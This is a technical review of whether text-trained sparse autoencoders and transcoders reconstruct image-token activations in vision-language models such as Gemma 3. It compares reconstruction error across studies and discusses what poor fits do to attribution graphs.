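Attention heads are hard to describe, as *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found using a tool for inspecting them one at a time. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku had three unrelated uses, connecting the parts of years, the parts of long words and successive line breaks. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" because an earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that position, and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. Nobody could have guessed this from the word alone. Similarly, an image token on a patch of water in the otter photograph may have received information about the animal from elsewhere in the picture. Explaining why a head attends to that patch requires knowing which features are active there, and this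 depends on how well the dictionary represents image tokens.

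## Do dictionaries trained on text reconstruct image-token activations?

Tests on SAEs suggest that dictionaries trained on text mostly fail to reconstruct image-token activations in a language model's early layers. In later layers, reconstruction improves in some models but not in others. Nobody has published the same test for transcoders, which attribution graphs need. The question matters because training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of computation, and the main ready-made dictionaries for Gemma 3 were trained only on text.

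### Dictionaries without images

Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, including the three that take images. McDougall and colleagues trained its SAEs and skip transcoders on activations from text with the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on chats that paired user prompts from two public datasets with replies generated by Gemma. They measured reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on 2,048 text sequences of 1,024 tokens each, so their values don't apply to image tokens.

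MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, is a second case. SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* contains top-k transcoders for layers 17 and 29 of the 4B model. The lab, at the University of New Haven, studies why medical vision-language models are sensitive to the wording of a question. It had found two features that seemed to be involved by using Gemma Scope 2, and then trained transcoders of its own on radiology reports. These are the texts that accompany scans, without the scans. The lab gives the explained variance on three kinds of text, which converts to FVU by subtracting it from 1:

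| Test text | FVU at layer 17 | FVU at layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports, as in training | 0.0036 | 0.0015 |
| Clinical questions | 0.0352 | 0.0373 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.1160 | 0.0389 |

It is not clear that layer 17 does something specifically medical, as SAIL Lab infers from the larger loss there. The error on Wikipedia is about 32 times the error on reports at layer 17, but it is also about 26 times at layer 29, and each test used only 64 documents. Still, changing from one kind of English to another multiplied the error at both layers. Gemma Scope 2 should be less sensitive to such changes because its training text was far more varied, but none of that text resembled an image token. SAIL Lab warns that the fit of its own transcoders at image positions is untested.

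### Image tokens in a frozen language model

A text-trained dictionary may fit a vision-language model badly either because training on images changed the language model after the dictionary was made, or because the image tokens themselves are unlike text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ruled out the first reason by freezing the language model, Gemma 2 2B. They also froze the vision encoder, CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and trained only a linear adapter that converts each of CLIP's 256 image vectors to the width of the language model.

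The adapter was trained on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instructions with answers. The resulting model was usable, correctly answering 72.6 percent of the questions in POPE, a test of whether models can tell if particular objects are in a picture. The first 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 69.2 percent, and its successor scored 87 percent.

Venhoff and colleagues then applied text-trained SAEs from the first Gemma Scope collection to the residual stream at all 26 layers. For each layer $\ell$ they computed the average squared error over the $N$ image tokens:

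$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert v_i^{\ell} - \text{SAE}_\ell(v_i^{\ell})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $v_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at image token $i$. They also measured the fraction of the dictionary's features that were active, because an SAE that needs far more features than usual no longer gives a sparse description. They used 5,000 examples and made a text-only version of each, replacing the picture with a written statement of the answer, to get a baseline for how well the SAEs worked on comparable text.

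In the early layers, image tokens had a high error and activated an unusually large share of features. Both measures fell to the level of text at around layer 18. For 1,000 examples, GPT-4o also judged whether the description of any of the three strongest features clearly matched something in the image. Matches became much more common at about the same depth, in the middle to late layers. The researchers conclude that the adapter cannot put image information into the form that early layers use for words, and that the language model gradually converts it.

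However, the error $E_\ell$ depends on how large the vectors are, unlike the FVU. Suppose the text vectors at some layer have a variance of 10 and the SAE's mean squared error on them is 1, while the image vectors have a variance of 100 and an error of 10. The error is ten times as high for the image, but the FVU is 0.1 in both cases. Larger vectors can also push more features over their JumpReLU thresholds, so the count of active features can depend on size too. The matches with GPT-4o are less sensitive to size and support the general finding, but they don't measure how much of each activation the SAE reconstructed.

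The good fit after layer 18 is also less reassuring because the model may have finished using the image tokens by then. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set the residual stream to zero at all image positions of LLaVA-NeXT, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions in early layers but had almost no effect on their coherence after layer 12, though a coherent description can still be wrong. Steering the image tokens, by adding a vector that should change what the model describes, also had less effect in deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention and likewise found that most of the transfer from image to question happened in the lower layers. If Gemma is similar, text-trained dictionaries fit the image tokens best in the layers where those tokens least affect the output.

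### The same test on other models

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with three language models and three vision encoders (CLIP, plus DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learned from images without captions). As before, they froze everything except the adapter. They then trained a second version of each adapter with an additional penalty, a method they call VISTA.

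| Language model | Image tokens with the ordinary adapter | Image tokens with the VISTA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | High error and many active features at first, close to text only in the last layers | Close to text from the first layer |
| Gemma 2 9B | The same pattern | Close to text from the first layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | High error and many active features in every layer | Close to text from the first layer |

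The late improvement is therefore real in Gemma 2 but not a general property of language models. Kravets and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal representations are harder for an adapter to reach, but their experiment varied the dictionary along with the language model. The SAEs for Gemma 2 came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 features, whereas those for Llama came from Llama Scope and were eight times as wide as the residual stream. Llama Scope may simply generalise less well. Applying two independently trained dictionaries to the same Llama model would help settle this.

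### Does a better-fitting adapter explain the model?

The penalty in VISTA is the SAE's own reconstruction error on the image tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\left\lVert \text{SAE}_\ell(v^{\ell}) - v^{\ell}\right\rVert^2$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the usual loss for predicting the right words. The second is the average error over a set of layers $M$, here the first five. The language model and the SAEs are frozen, so training can reduce this error only by changing the adapter to move the image vectors towards what the dictionary can represent.

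A low error in those five layers is expected, because the training minimised it directly. It could also come partly from shorter image vectors, which have a smaller squared error at the same FVU. The results in later layers are more informative. Image tokens stayed close to text there too. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the rate at which feature descriptions matched the picture about tripled on average across layers. The rate was similar for 500 images that differed in style from the training photographs.

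One might argue that the new adapter only makes visible what was already in the model. After all, the language model has the same weights and still answers questions about pictures. But its answers change. GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects in photographs and their relations, shows how much this varies:

| Language model and encoder | GQA, ordinary adapter | GQA, VISTA adapter |
|---|---|---|
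| Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2 | 43.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B with CLIP | 49.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DINOv2 | 41.0% | 51.6% |

A gain of ten points shows that the language model receives substantially different information from the image, or receives it in a form it can use better. Interventions on the image tokens support this. Kravets and colleagues tried to remove an object from the model's description by subtracting the text SAE's direction for that object from the relevant image tokens. For Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, these attempts scored an average of 1.43 with the VISTA adapter and 0.22 with the ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 2. The ordinary model evidently does not represent objects along those directions in the first few layers, where Kravets and colleagues intervened.

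VISTA changes the model instead of explaining it. That is fine for someone building a new vision-language model who wants it to be interpretable from the start. It doesn't help explain Gemma 3 4B as Google released it, because an explanation of a model with a different adapter might not hold for the original.

### When the language model has learned from images

In most vision-language models, including Gemma 3, the language model was also trained on images. This training could teach it to convert image tokens into text-like features sooner, or to develop visual features that have no counterpart in text. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li et al., 2025) tested text-trained SAEs on three such models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B receives vectors from a vision encoder, as Gemma 3 does. Chameleon-7B and its variant Anole-7B instead convert an image into entries from a fixed visual vocabulary and process these like words. The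 SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and tested on data from web pages with both text and images.

On Chameleon and Anole, the text-trained SAEs did worse than replacing all the activations with zeros. On Chameleon, an average of 24,757.6 of the 131,072 features were active per token. Lou and colleagues blame the many visual tokens that never occurred in the SAE's training. The count on Anole was an unremarkable 62.1 even though the reconstruction was just as useless, so a normal count doesn't rule out this failure. On LLaVA-NeXT, the text-trained SAE worked better, but not as well as one trained on images and text.

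LLaVA-NeXT-7B started as Mistral-7B, a text model. An SAE trained on Mistral-7B and one trained on LLaVA-NeXT, both with text, had nearly the same loss on every test, with or without images. The bad fit therefore seems to come from the image tokens rather than from changes to the language model during training on images. The tests covered only one layer per model, layer 16 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 8 in the other two, so they don't establish whether the fit improves with depth. They also don't give a separate error for image positions.

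Experiments on LLaVA-NeXT that didn't use a dictionary make the poor fit less surprising. For pairs of image categories, Rajaram and colleagues looked for a direction that would make the model describe one as the other. Directions computed from images worked well, but those computed from the category names did no better than random vectors when added to the image tokens. A dictionary whose features all come from text probably has the same problem.

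### A feature can fire on the right image and still explain little

These findings seem to conflict with an earlier and better-known result. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used only text to train SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that also responded to images of the same concept, most famously the Golden Gate Bridge.

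Chen, Gallifant and colleagues found something similar in an open model. They took SAEs trained on Gemma 2B, from the first generation of Gemma, and applied them to a LLaVA model built on it. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures. For each category they looked for the features that the most pictures had in common, using 100 pictures per category. These are results for dolphins and clouds, with the descriptions that the features had received from text:

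| Layer | Pictures of dolphins | Pictures of clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30 of 100) | Possessive pronouns (4 of 100) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25 of 100) | Weather conditions (24 of 100) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88 of 100) | Aerial activities (62 of 100) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna (77 of 100) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92 of 100) |

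The features were nonsensical at layer 0 and mostly sensible by layer 10, which fits the measurements on Gemma 2. Another common feature for clouds at layer 12 was about cloud computing. A simple classifier that used features from the middle layers to classify the pictures nearly matched the vision encoder's macro F1 score of 0.85 (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the categories).

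A feature can fire on a fitting image even when the dictionary reconstructs the activation poorly, so checking which features are active is not enough to judge reconstruction. For example, an image token's activation might have only two coordinates, (3, 4), and the dictionary might have a single feature for "otter", whose encoder and decoder both equal (1, 0). The feature has an activation of 3, which is right if the picture shows an otter. But the reconstruction is (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 4). That error accounts for 16 of the activation's squared length of 25, or 64 percent. The missing second coordinate might represent the texture of the fur, the animal's position in the frame, or something that has no name in English.

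The same is true of classification, which requires only enough information to tell a dolphin from a skyscraper. Chen and colleagues got better results when they recorded only whether each feature was active, not how strongly, but a reconstruction depends on the strengths. They had also removed features that appeared in more than 1,000 pictures, and Venhoff and colleagues removed those that were active on more than 5 percent of their images. This makes sense in a search for meaningful features, but the reconstruction includes the common features too, and so would an attribution graph.

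### From SAEs to transcoders

All these measurements concern SAEs, and those on Gemma used the residual stream. Building a graph requires transcoders, which predict what an MLP adds to the stream. It is hard to say whether text-trained transcoders would do better or worse than SAEs on image tokens.

Transcoders might do better than SAEs because they have less to reconstruct. The residual stream at an image position still contains the vector that came from the vision encoder, along with everything the layers have added since. An SAE has to reconstruct all of it, while a transcoder can ignore whatever the MLP ignores. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B are near-copies of single neurons is also encouraging. A feature with almost the same input and output vectors as a neuron should behave like that neuron on an image token, even if it was learned from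 text. But these copies are rare in the early layers, where the SAEs had the most trouble.

On the other hand, image tokens may activate neurons that text rarely activates, and training on text would have taught the transcoder little about what those neurons do. MLPs are also nonlinear, so a good approximation on one kind of input can be a bad one on another, as happened with the MedGemma transcoders on text. The skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have a linear path that helps with part of the computation, but this path was also trained on text.

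The results from Gemma 2 don't carry over directly to Gemma 3 either. Gemma 3 has a different vision encoder, its image tokens attend to each other in both directions, and its language model was trained on images. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma 3 4B on text alone and on a mixture of text and images, but they evaluated each on the kind of data it was trained on, so their comparison doesn't test a text-trained transcoder on image tokens.

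### What a poor fit does to the graph

Each of an image's 256 positions has an error node in every one of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, for a total of 8,704 per image. If the transcoders fit well, most of these nodes are too small to matter. If they fit poorly, the error nodes carry most of the image's effect, and it can't be traced back past them.

Suppose that a fur feature at an image position has a preactivation of 5, ignoring biases. Other features contribute 1.0, the image tokens contribute 0.5 directly, and error nodes contribute 3.5. Only the 20 percent from features can be traced further back, and 10 percent has already reached the image. If the inputs to those features divide in the same way, and so on down the layers, the share that eventually reaches the image tokens is at most

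$$0.1 + 0.2\times 0.1 + 0.2^2\times 0.1 + \dots = 0.125$$

The other 87.5 percent ends in error nodes. This example uses invented numbers and treats all contributions as positive, but it shows how quickly the explained share shrinks when each step loses more than half of it.

Such a graph would still show that the patch with the otter's head mattered, since every error node has a layer and a position, but not what the model had recognised there. The greater danger is that a reader would see clearly labelled features for the words of the prompt next to unexplained errors for the picture, and might conclude that the model relied mainly on the words. The local replacement model would still match the original exactly, so the match cannot be used to detect this problem.

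The kind of dictionary also affects how it fails on image tokens. If a JumpReLU transcoder activated as many features as the SAE on Chameleon did, 256 image tokens would produce more than six million feature nodes in a single layer. A top-k transcoder activates a fixed number of features, so a bad fit shows up in the error nodes instead. Either kind can also activate the wrong features, such as one labelled "cooking recipes" on a picture of a dolphin, and nothing about the resulting node shows that its label doesn't apply to images.

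### The missing measurement

The most direct test would be to run Gemma 3 4B on a varied set of images with questions and apply the text-trained transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 at every layer. One would then compute the FVU separately for image positions and text positions. For the set of image positions $I$, it is

$$\text{FVU}_I^{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i\in I}\left\lVert y_i^{\ell}-\hat{y}_i^{\ell}\right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i\in I}\left\lVert y_i^{\ell}-\bar{y}_I^{\ell}\right\rVert^2}$$

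where $y_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP's output at position $i$, $\hat{y}_i^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction and $\bar{y}_I^{\ell}$ is the average output over the image positions only. The choice of average is important. Suppose that one coordinate of the output varies around 10 at image positions with a variance of 1, while the average over all positions is 0. A transcoder with a mean squared error of 1 has an FVU of 1 / 1 = 1 by the formula above, so it is no better than a constant. Measured against the overall average, its FVU would be 1 / (1 + 100), or about 0.01, which looks excellent.

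A single FVU computed over all positions can also hide poor reconstruction of image tokens. For example, if test data has 2,000 text tokens and 256 image tokens, all with the same variance, an FVU of 0.05 on text and 0.5 on the image gives a combined value of (2,000 × 0.05 + 256 × 0.5) / 2,256, or about 0.10. The transcoder would seem decent even though it misses half of the variance at the image positions. Averaging over layers can similarly hide a poor fit in only the first few layers. Damianos and colleagues report an FVU of 0.049 averaged over all layers, with no separate values for image and text. Their transcoders were trained on images and may fit them well, but we can't confirm that from this average.

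Testing those transcoders, or the ones from Yang and colleagues, on the same positions would be a useful comparison. If their error were also high, the image tokens would be hard to describe sparsely with any dictionary of that size, and the lack of images in Gemma Scope 2's training would not be the main problem.

It would also help to know how much the reconstruction errors affect the model's answers. Rajaram and colleagues tested this for SAEs they had trained on images and text. They inserted the reconstructions at image positions, text positions or both, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. On three benchmarks of questions about images, replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly, while replacing all tokens lowered it almost to chance. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the text tokens, which a combined score would not have shown. The researchers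 suspect that the multiple-choice questions were too unlike the captions in the training data.

Even this test needs to be reported with the FVU, because a bad reconstruction might not visibly change the descriptions. Three of the five SAEs were for layers 16, 20 and 24, where even zeroing the image tokens hardly affects them. For Gemma 3, the early layers matter most, because information from the image is probably still moving to the text positions there. If the FVU on image tokens in those layers is close to its value on text, that would justify using Gemma Scope 2 for tracing images. An FVU near 1 would mean that its transcoders do no better there than a constant, and that the graph of the image would consist mostly of errors.

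## What improves when transcoders are also trained on images?

Both groups that traced Gemma 3 4B trained their transcoders on images as well as text. This should help, since text-trained dictionaries often fit image tokens badly, but neither group measured how much it helped at the image positions. Experiments on other models suggest that image training improves the fit, but that image tokens remain harder to reconstruct than text.

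### Two training recipes

Yang and colleagues combined a general text corpus with captioned photographs from ImageNet and questions about pictures from the Cauldron, a collection of 50 datasets that they sampled evenly. Damianos and colleagues trained in two stages, first on text-only instructions for many kinds of task, then on a balanced mixture of captioned photographs (COCO), questions about photographs (VQAv2) and questions about computer-generated scenes (CLEVR). COCO has captions but no instructions, so they added prompts such as "Describe the image".

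| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 144,000 passages of 2,048 tokens | 200 million tokens |
| Images with text | 144,000 from ImageNet, 72,000 from the Cauldron | 300 million tokens, including the text |
| Features per layer | 163,840 | 40,960 |
| Active features per position | 48 | 64 |
| Computation | About 60 hours on eight H100 processors | About 7 hours per layer on one A100 |

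These dictionaries are larger than the model they describe. In Yang and colleagues' version, the encoder and decoder matrices for all 34 layers contain about 28.5 billion parameters, roughly seven times as many as Gemma 3 4B. The matrices in the other version contain about 7.1 billion.

### How much of the training data is images?

In Yang and colleagues' mixture, 60 percent of the examples contain an image. But a text passage has 2,048 tokens and an image only 256, so the token counts look very different:

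$$144{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \approx 295 \text{ million text tokens}$$

$$(144{,}000 + 72{,}000) \times 256 \approx 55 \text{ million image tokens}$$

Images account for about 16 percent of these tokens, or slightly less counting the text of the captions and questions. If every position counts equally, even this multimodal dictionary is trained mostly on text. Equal weighting is a natural choice, and *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes SAEs that also treat image patches and text tokens as equivalent units.

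The number of tokens isn't the only thing that matters, because positions with larger errors contribute more to the loss. *SalQ-VLM* (2025), which is about storing vision-language models with fewer bits per weight, splits a similar reconstruction loss by token type. If there are $N_v$ image tokens with an average error of $e_v$, and $N_t$ text tokens with an average error of $e_t$, then the images' share of the loss is

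$$\frac{N_v\,e_v}{N_v\,e_v + N_t\,e_t}$$

In that work, image tokens dominate the loss because there are more of them. In Yang and colleagues' mixture, most tokens are text, so the average error at an image token would have to be 5.3 times the average error at a text token for images to make up half of the loss.

Many of the image tokens may also be redundant. In discussing how to find examples for interpreting features, Yang and colleagues note that most pictures are too simple for all 256 tokens to activate distinct features. In unfavourable cases, they write, a whole image explains no more than a single text token. The same problem probably affects training, since a dictionary learns little more from two hundred patches of blue sky than from one.

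Damianos and colleagues used a much larger share of images. If a typical item in their second stage has 64 text tokens alongside its 256 image tokens, image tokens make up 240 million of the 300 million tokens in that stage and 48 percent of all 500 million. The images also came last, so training ended on the kind of data that the group later traced.

### What the lower error means

Yang and colleagues compared transcoders trained only on the text in their data mixture with transcoders trained on the whole mixture. Training on the whole mixture gave a lower FVU in every layer. The gap was largest in the middle layers, around layer 15, and shrank towards the top. The researchers suggest that visual features further constrain the dictionary and make the model's representations easier to explain. They also take the large gap in the middle layers as a sign that the model integrates visual information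 there.

However, as they acknowledge, they scored each transcoder only on its own kind of data, so their experiment fills two of the four cells in this table:

| Training data | FVU on text | FVU on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Measured | Not measured |
| Text and images | Not measured | Measured, and lower |

Measuring the benefit of training on images would require comparing two values in the same column. The right column would show whether image training helps with images, and the left column would show whether it makes text reconstruction worse.

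The FVU can even fall without any improvement in reconstruction, because adding images can raise the variance of the test data. Suppose that one coordinate of an MLP's output has a variance of 1 at text positions and also at image positions, but an average of 0 for text and 2 for images. In a mixture with 16 percent images, the variance is

$$1 + 0.16 \times 0.84 \times (2 - 0)^2 \approx 1.54$$

A transcoder with a mean squared error of 0.1 everywhere has an FVU of 0.1 on the text and about 0.065 on the mixture. It appears to be a third better on the mixture, but it needs only one feature that distinguishes images from text to keep the same error there. If image tokens are harder to reconstruct, however, they raise the FVU on the mixture, and the improvement from image training is larger than it looks.

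Lou and colleagues provide better evidence that training on images helps. On LLaVA-NeXT, they compared an SAE trained on images and text with one trained on text alone, using the same test data, and the first did better. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, varied the training more systematically. They continued training the Llama Scope SAEs on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 50,000 images with questions from VQAv2, with 575 image tokens per image, and a mask determined which positions contributed to the loss. As a control, they also trained SAEs from random initialization.

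| Starting point | Positions used in training | Tokens | Mean FVU | FVU in the worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-trained SAE | Text | 3.2 million | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Text-trained SAE | Image | 28.4 million | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| Text-trained SAE | All | 31.6 million | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Random values | All | 31.6 million | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The last two rows differ only in the starting point, so starting from a text dictionary evidently helps when training on images. This supports Damianos and colleagues' decision to train on text first. But 31.6 million tokens is a short training run, and the advantage might disappear with ten times as much data.

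The SAEs trained on image positions had about seven times the error of those trained on text positions, despite seeing nine times as many tokens. Part of this gap may arise because the text consisted of short questions about photographs, which are more uniform than ordinary writing. Still, the image SAEs' mean FVU of 0.037 is low. Kravets and colleagues had found a high error on image tokens at every depth of Llama when they used text-trained SAEs without retraining them. The two experiments used different vision-language models and error measures, but together they suggest that the high error came mainly from the lack of images in training, and that training on a fairly small number of images greatly reduces it.

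Naghashyar and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder vector before and after the additional training. Training on text positions only hardly changed the vectors' direction, while training with image positions rotated them a lot in the early layers and much less in the later ones. Image training therefore seems to replace many early features and keep most of the late ones. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that text-trained SAEs fit image tokens worst in the early layers, and it suggests that images would help most in the early layers of Gemma 3 too. The gap that Yang and colleagues found in the middle layers doesn't contradict this, because it is a difference between scores on two different kinds of data.

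### How many features should be active?

Damianos and colleagues tried several ways of keeping their transcoders sparse:

| Method | Average FVU over all layers |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.078 |
| Top-32 | 0.051 |
| Top-64 | 0.049 |
| Top-128 | 0.049 |
| Top-256 | 0.054 |

The L1 penalty, which adds the total activation times a constant $\lambda$ to the training loss, also makes strong features weaker than they should be. If the best activation for a feature is 5, minimising $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = 5 - \lambda/2$, which is 4.5 when $\lambda = 1$. Top-k doesn't have this problem. The gap also depends on the strength of the penalty, since a weaker one would reduce the error and leave more features active.

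Going from 64 to 256 active features per position made the fit slightly worse. A top-256 transcoder could in principle copy a top-64 one by giving the other 192 features tiny activations, so the difference must come from how well training worked, not from what the dictionary can express. At least for this amount of data, 64 features seem to be enough.

All the transcoders in this comparison were trained on images, and the averages don't separate image from text positions, so the comparison doesn't show what the images contributed.

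### Dead features in the early layers

Some features in a dictionary hardly ever activate. Yang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays below a small threshold for an extended part of training, and count it as active again if it recovers. They found many more dead features in early layers, such as layer 3, than in middle layers, such as layer 15. The share of dead features also depended strongly on the size of the dictionary, which they set to 32, 64 or 128 times the width of the residual stream.

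Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The early layers may contain condensed embeddings from the vision encoder, in which many visual properties are superposed. Or these layers may need a much larger dictionary to separate the properties. Under the second explanation, a dictionary too small to give each property its own feature relies on a compact group of general-purpose features. These fill the 48 places at most token positions and leave the remaining features idle, so a dictionary could be too small even though many of its features are dead.

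A third possibility has nothing to do with images. In a top-k transcoder, only the k most active features affect the output, so training corrects only those, and a feature that starts badly may never improve. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* describes a common remedy, an auxiliary loss that requires an additional set of features to reconstruct the activation. Yang and colleagues trained on the reconstruction error alone. Their features also had less opportunity to learn. Each was active about 103,000 times on average (350 million positions with 48 active features at each), compared with about 780,000 times in Damianos and colleagues' smaller dictionaries.

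Counting the dead features in the transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained on text alone would help decide between these explanations. If their early layers had just as many dead features, the vision encoder could not be the cause. Training with an auxiliary loss would test the third explanation directly.

Dead features make the size of a dictionary misleading. If three quarters of the 163,840 features in a layer were dead, 40,960 would remain, the number Damianos and colleagues started with. Some of the live features may be redundant too, since Yang and colleagues often see near-duplicate visual features in their graphs. They also report no reliable way to extract the low-level features, such as colours and patterns, that they expect in the early layers. The image enters the language model in these layers, so the start of a trace is hard to read.

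Layer 11 also stood out, because its training curve had a different shape from those of its neighbours and its transcoder was harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's global attention. That can't be the full explanation, because layers 5, 17, 23 and 29 of Gemma 3 4B (counting from 0) also use global attention, and Yang and colleagues don't describe the same effect there. An image with a caption also fits within the reach of local attention, so global attention makes a difference only for the long text passages.

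### The text that comes with the images

Choosing image data also means choosing text, because captions and questions come with the pictures. For example, Rajaram and colleagues trained five SAEs for LLaVA-NeXT on ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. They shuffled image and text tokens together, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active at a time.

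They first tested the SAEs on captions from the same dataset that they had kept out of training. The measure was the loss recovered, which compares the model's prediction loss $L$ in three conditions:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with zeros in their place. For example, if the loss is 2 with the original activations, 10 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 7.6 / 8, or 95 percent. The results were about as good as those for SAEs on text models.

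On multiple-choice questions, however, replacing all tokens ruined the answers, while replacing only the image tokens did little harm. The good results on captions support the researchers' suspicion that the text of the questions caused the failure. So a dictionary trained on more than a million images can still fail on a visual question because it can't represent the words.

Both recipes for Gemma 3 include some protection against this. Yang and colleagues' mixture consists mostly of general text, and the Cauldron has many types of question. Damianos and colleagues used varied instructions in the first stage but only captions and questions about images in the second, so the dictionary may have lost some of what it had learned. Measuring the FVU on ordinary text after each stage would show whether it did.

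The small loss of accuracy at the image positions is also limited evidence that the image features are good. Five features can hardly describe a patch of a photograph in detail, so perhaps the model didn't need much detail from those positions. It had little use for the image tokens in later layers, and it may have been able to answer some questions without the picture. Comparing the accuracy with the reconstruction to the accuracy with zeros at the same positions would test this.

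### Separate transcoders for images and text

Some image generators process image and text tokens with separate MLPs, which makes the two kinds of token easier to compare. FLUX.1 turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In its first 19 blocks, image and text tokens exchange information through attention, but each kind has its own MLP. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained one transcoder for each of these MLPs in 16 blocks. It did this for two versions of FLUX.1, schnell and dev, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its normalised error is comparable to the FVU.

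| Model | Error, image | Error, text | Active features, image | Active features, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.04–0.30 | 0.001–0.011 | 82–605 | 23–394 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.04–0.23 | 0.001–0.029 | 137–584 | 16–232 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.013–0.062 | 0.002–0.037 | 867–2,986 | 21–1,253 |

The ranges cover the 16 blocks. In both versions of FLUX.1, even the best image transcoder had a higher error than the worst text transcoder, although the image transcoders generally used more features. Mazur and colleagues' explanation is that the text MLPs mostly pass the prompt's content along, while most of the combining of that content with the picture happens in the image MLPs.

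Two details of the training probably exaggerate the difference. The software pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text data came from padding, which is presumably easy to reconstruct. The penalty on active features was also six times as strong for images as for text. Mazur and colleagues chose different values because a single value either left far too many image features active or ruined text reconstruction.

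Feature activations are much smaller in Stable Diffusion, so the same penalty had less effect. The image error fell to at most 0.062, but up to 2,986 features were active per token. Image tokens can therefore be reconstructed well, but this may take more features than anyone can read. The transcoders for Gemma 3 are limited to 48 or 64 active features at each position. If image tokens need more than that, whatever the features don't reconstruct ends up in the error nodes.

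The comparison with Gemma 3 is limited because Gemma processes both kinds of token with the same MLPs, and its image tokens come from a finished picture instead of noise. But the generators still show what happens to an attribution graph when one kind of token has a larger error. In FLUX.1[schnell], other readable features accounted for 84 percent of the input that the graph is meant to explain for target features at text positions, but only 46 percent at image positions. Error nodes, which here include some sources that the search had not followed up, accounted for another 30 percent at image positions, and input embeddings for 12 percent. The rest fell below the cut-offs or was removed in pruning.

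## Would cross-layer transcoders suit image tokens better than per-layer ones?

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to many layers, would probably remove some of the repetition in the traces of Gemma 3 4B by merging features that recur from layer to layer. A merged feature would still appear at every image position where it is active. Nobody seems to have trained a CLT for a vision-language model yet. In the closest experiment, on image encoders, CLTs performed about as well as per-layer transcoders but needed many more parameters.

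### Merging features across layers

In per-layer traces of images, Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph, and they suggest cross-layer designs as a remedy. They suspect that cross-layer superposition is a bigger problem for images than for text because image embeddings contain so many features. Some duplication is expected because per-layer transcoders tend to relearn a persistent concept in each layer, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also notes.

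On text, CLTs do merge such features. Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The per-layer graph had a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A long chain is also easier to break, because the trace may stop at any layer whose transcoder has no Copenhagen feature.

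The shorter paths seem to account for most of the CLT's advantage. On another prompt, features supplied 80 percent of the nodes' input in the CLT graph and 78 percent in the per-layer graph, counting influential nodes more heavily. Error nodes supplied the rest. Yet Ameisen and colleagues could follow 61 percent of the influence on the output all the way back to the input tokens with the CLT, and only 37 percent with per-layer transcoders. If the same share is lost at every step, one would expect

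$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to what they found. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

The same arithmetic suggests that CLTs could help more with images than with text, because image tokens tend to have larger reconstruction errors, which makes shorter paths more useful. If error nodes supplied half of the input at every step, 20 percent of the influence would remain traceable after 2.3 steps and 8 percent after 3.7.

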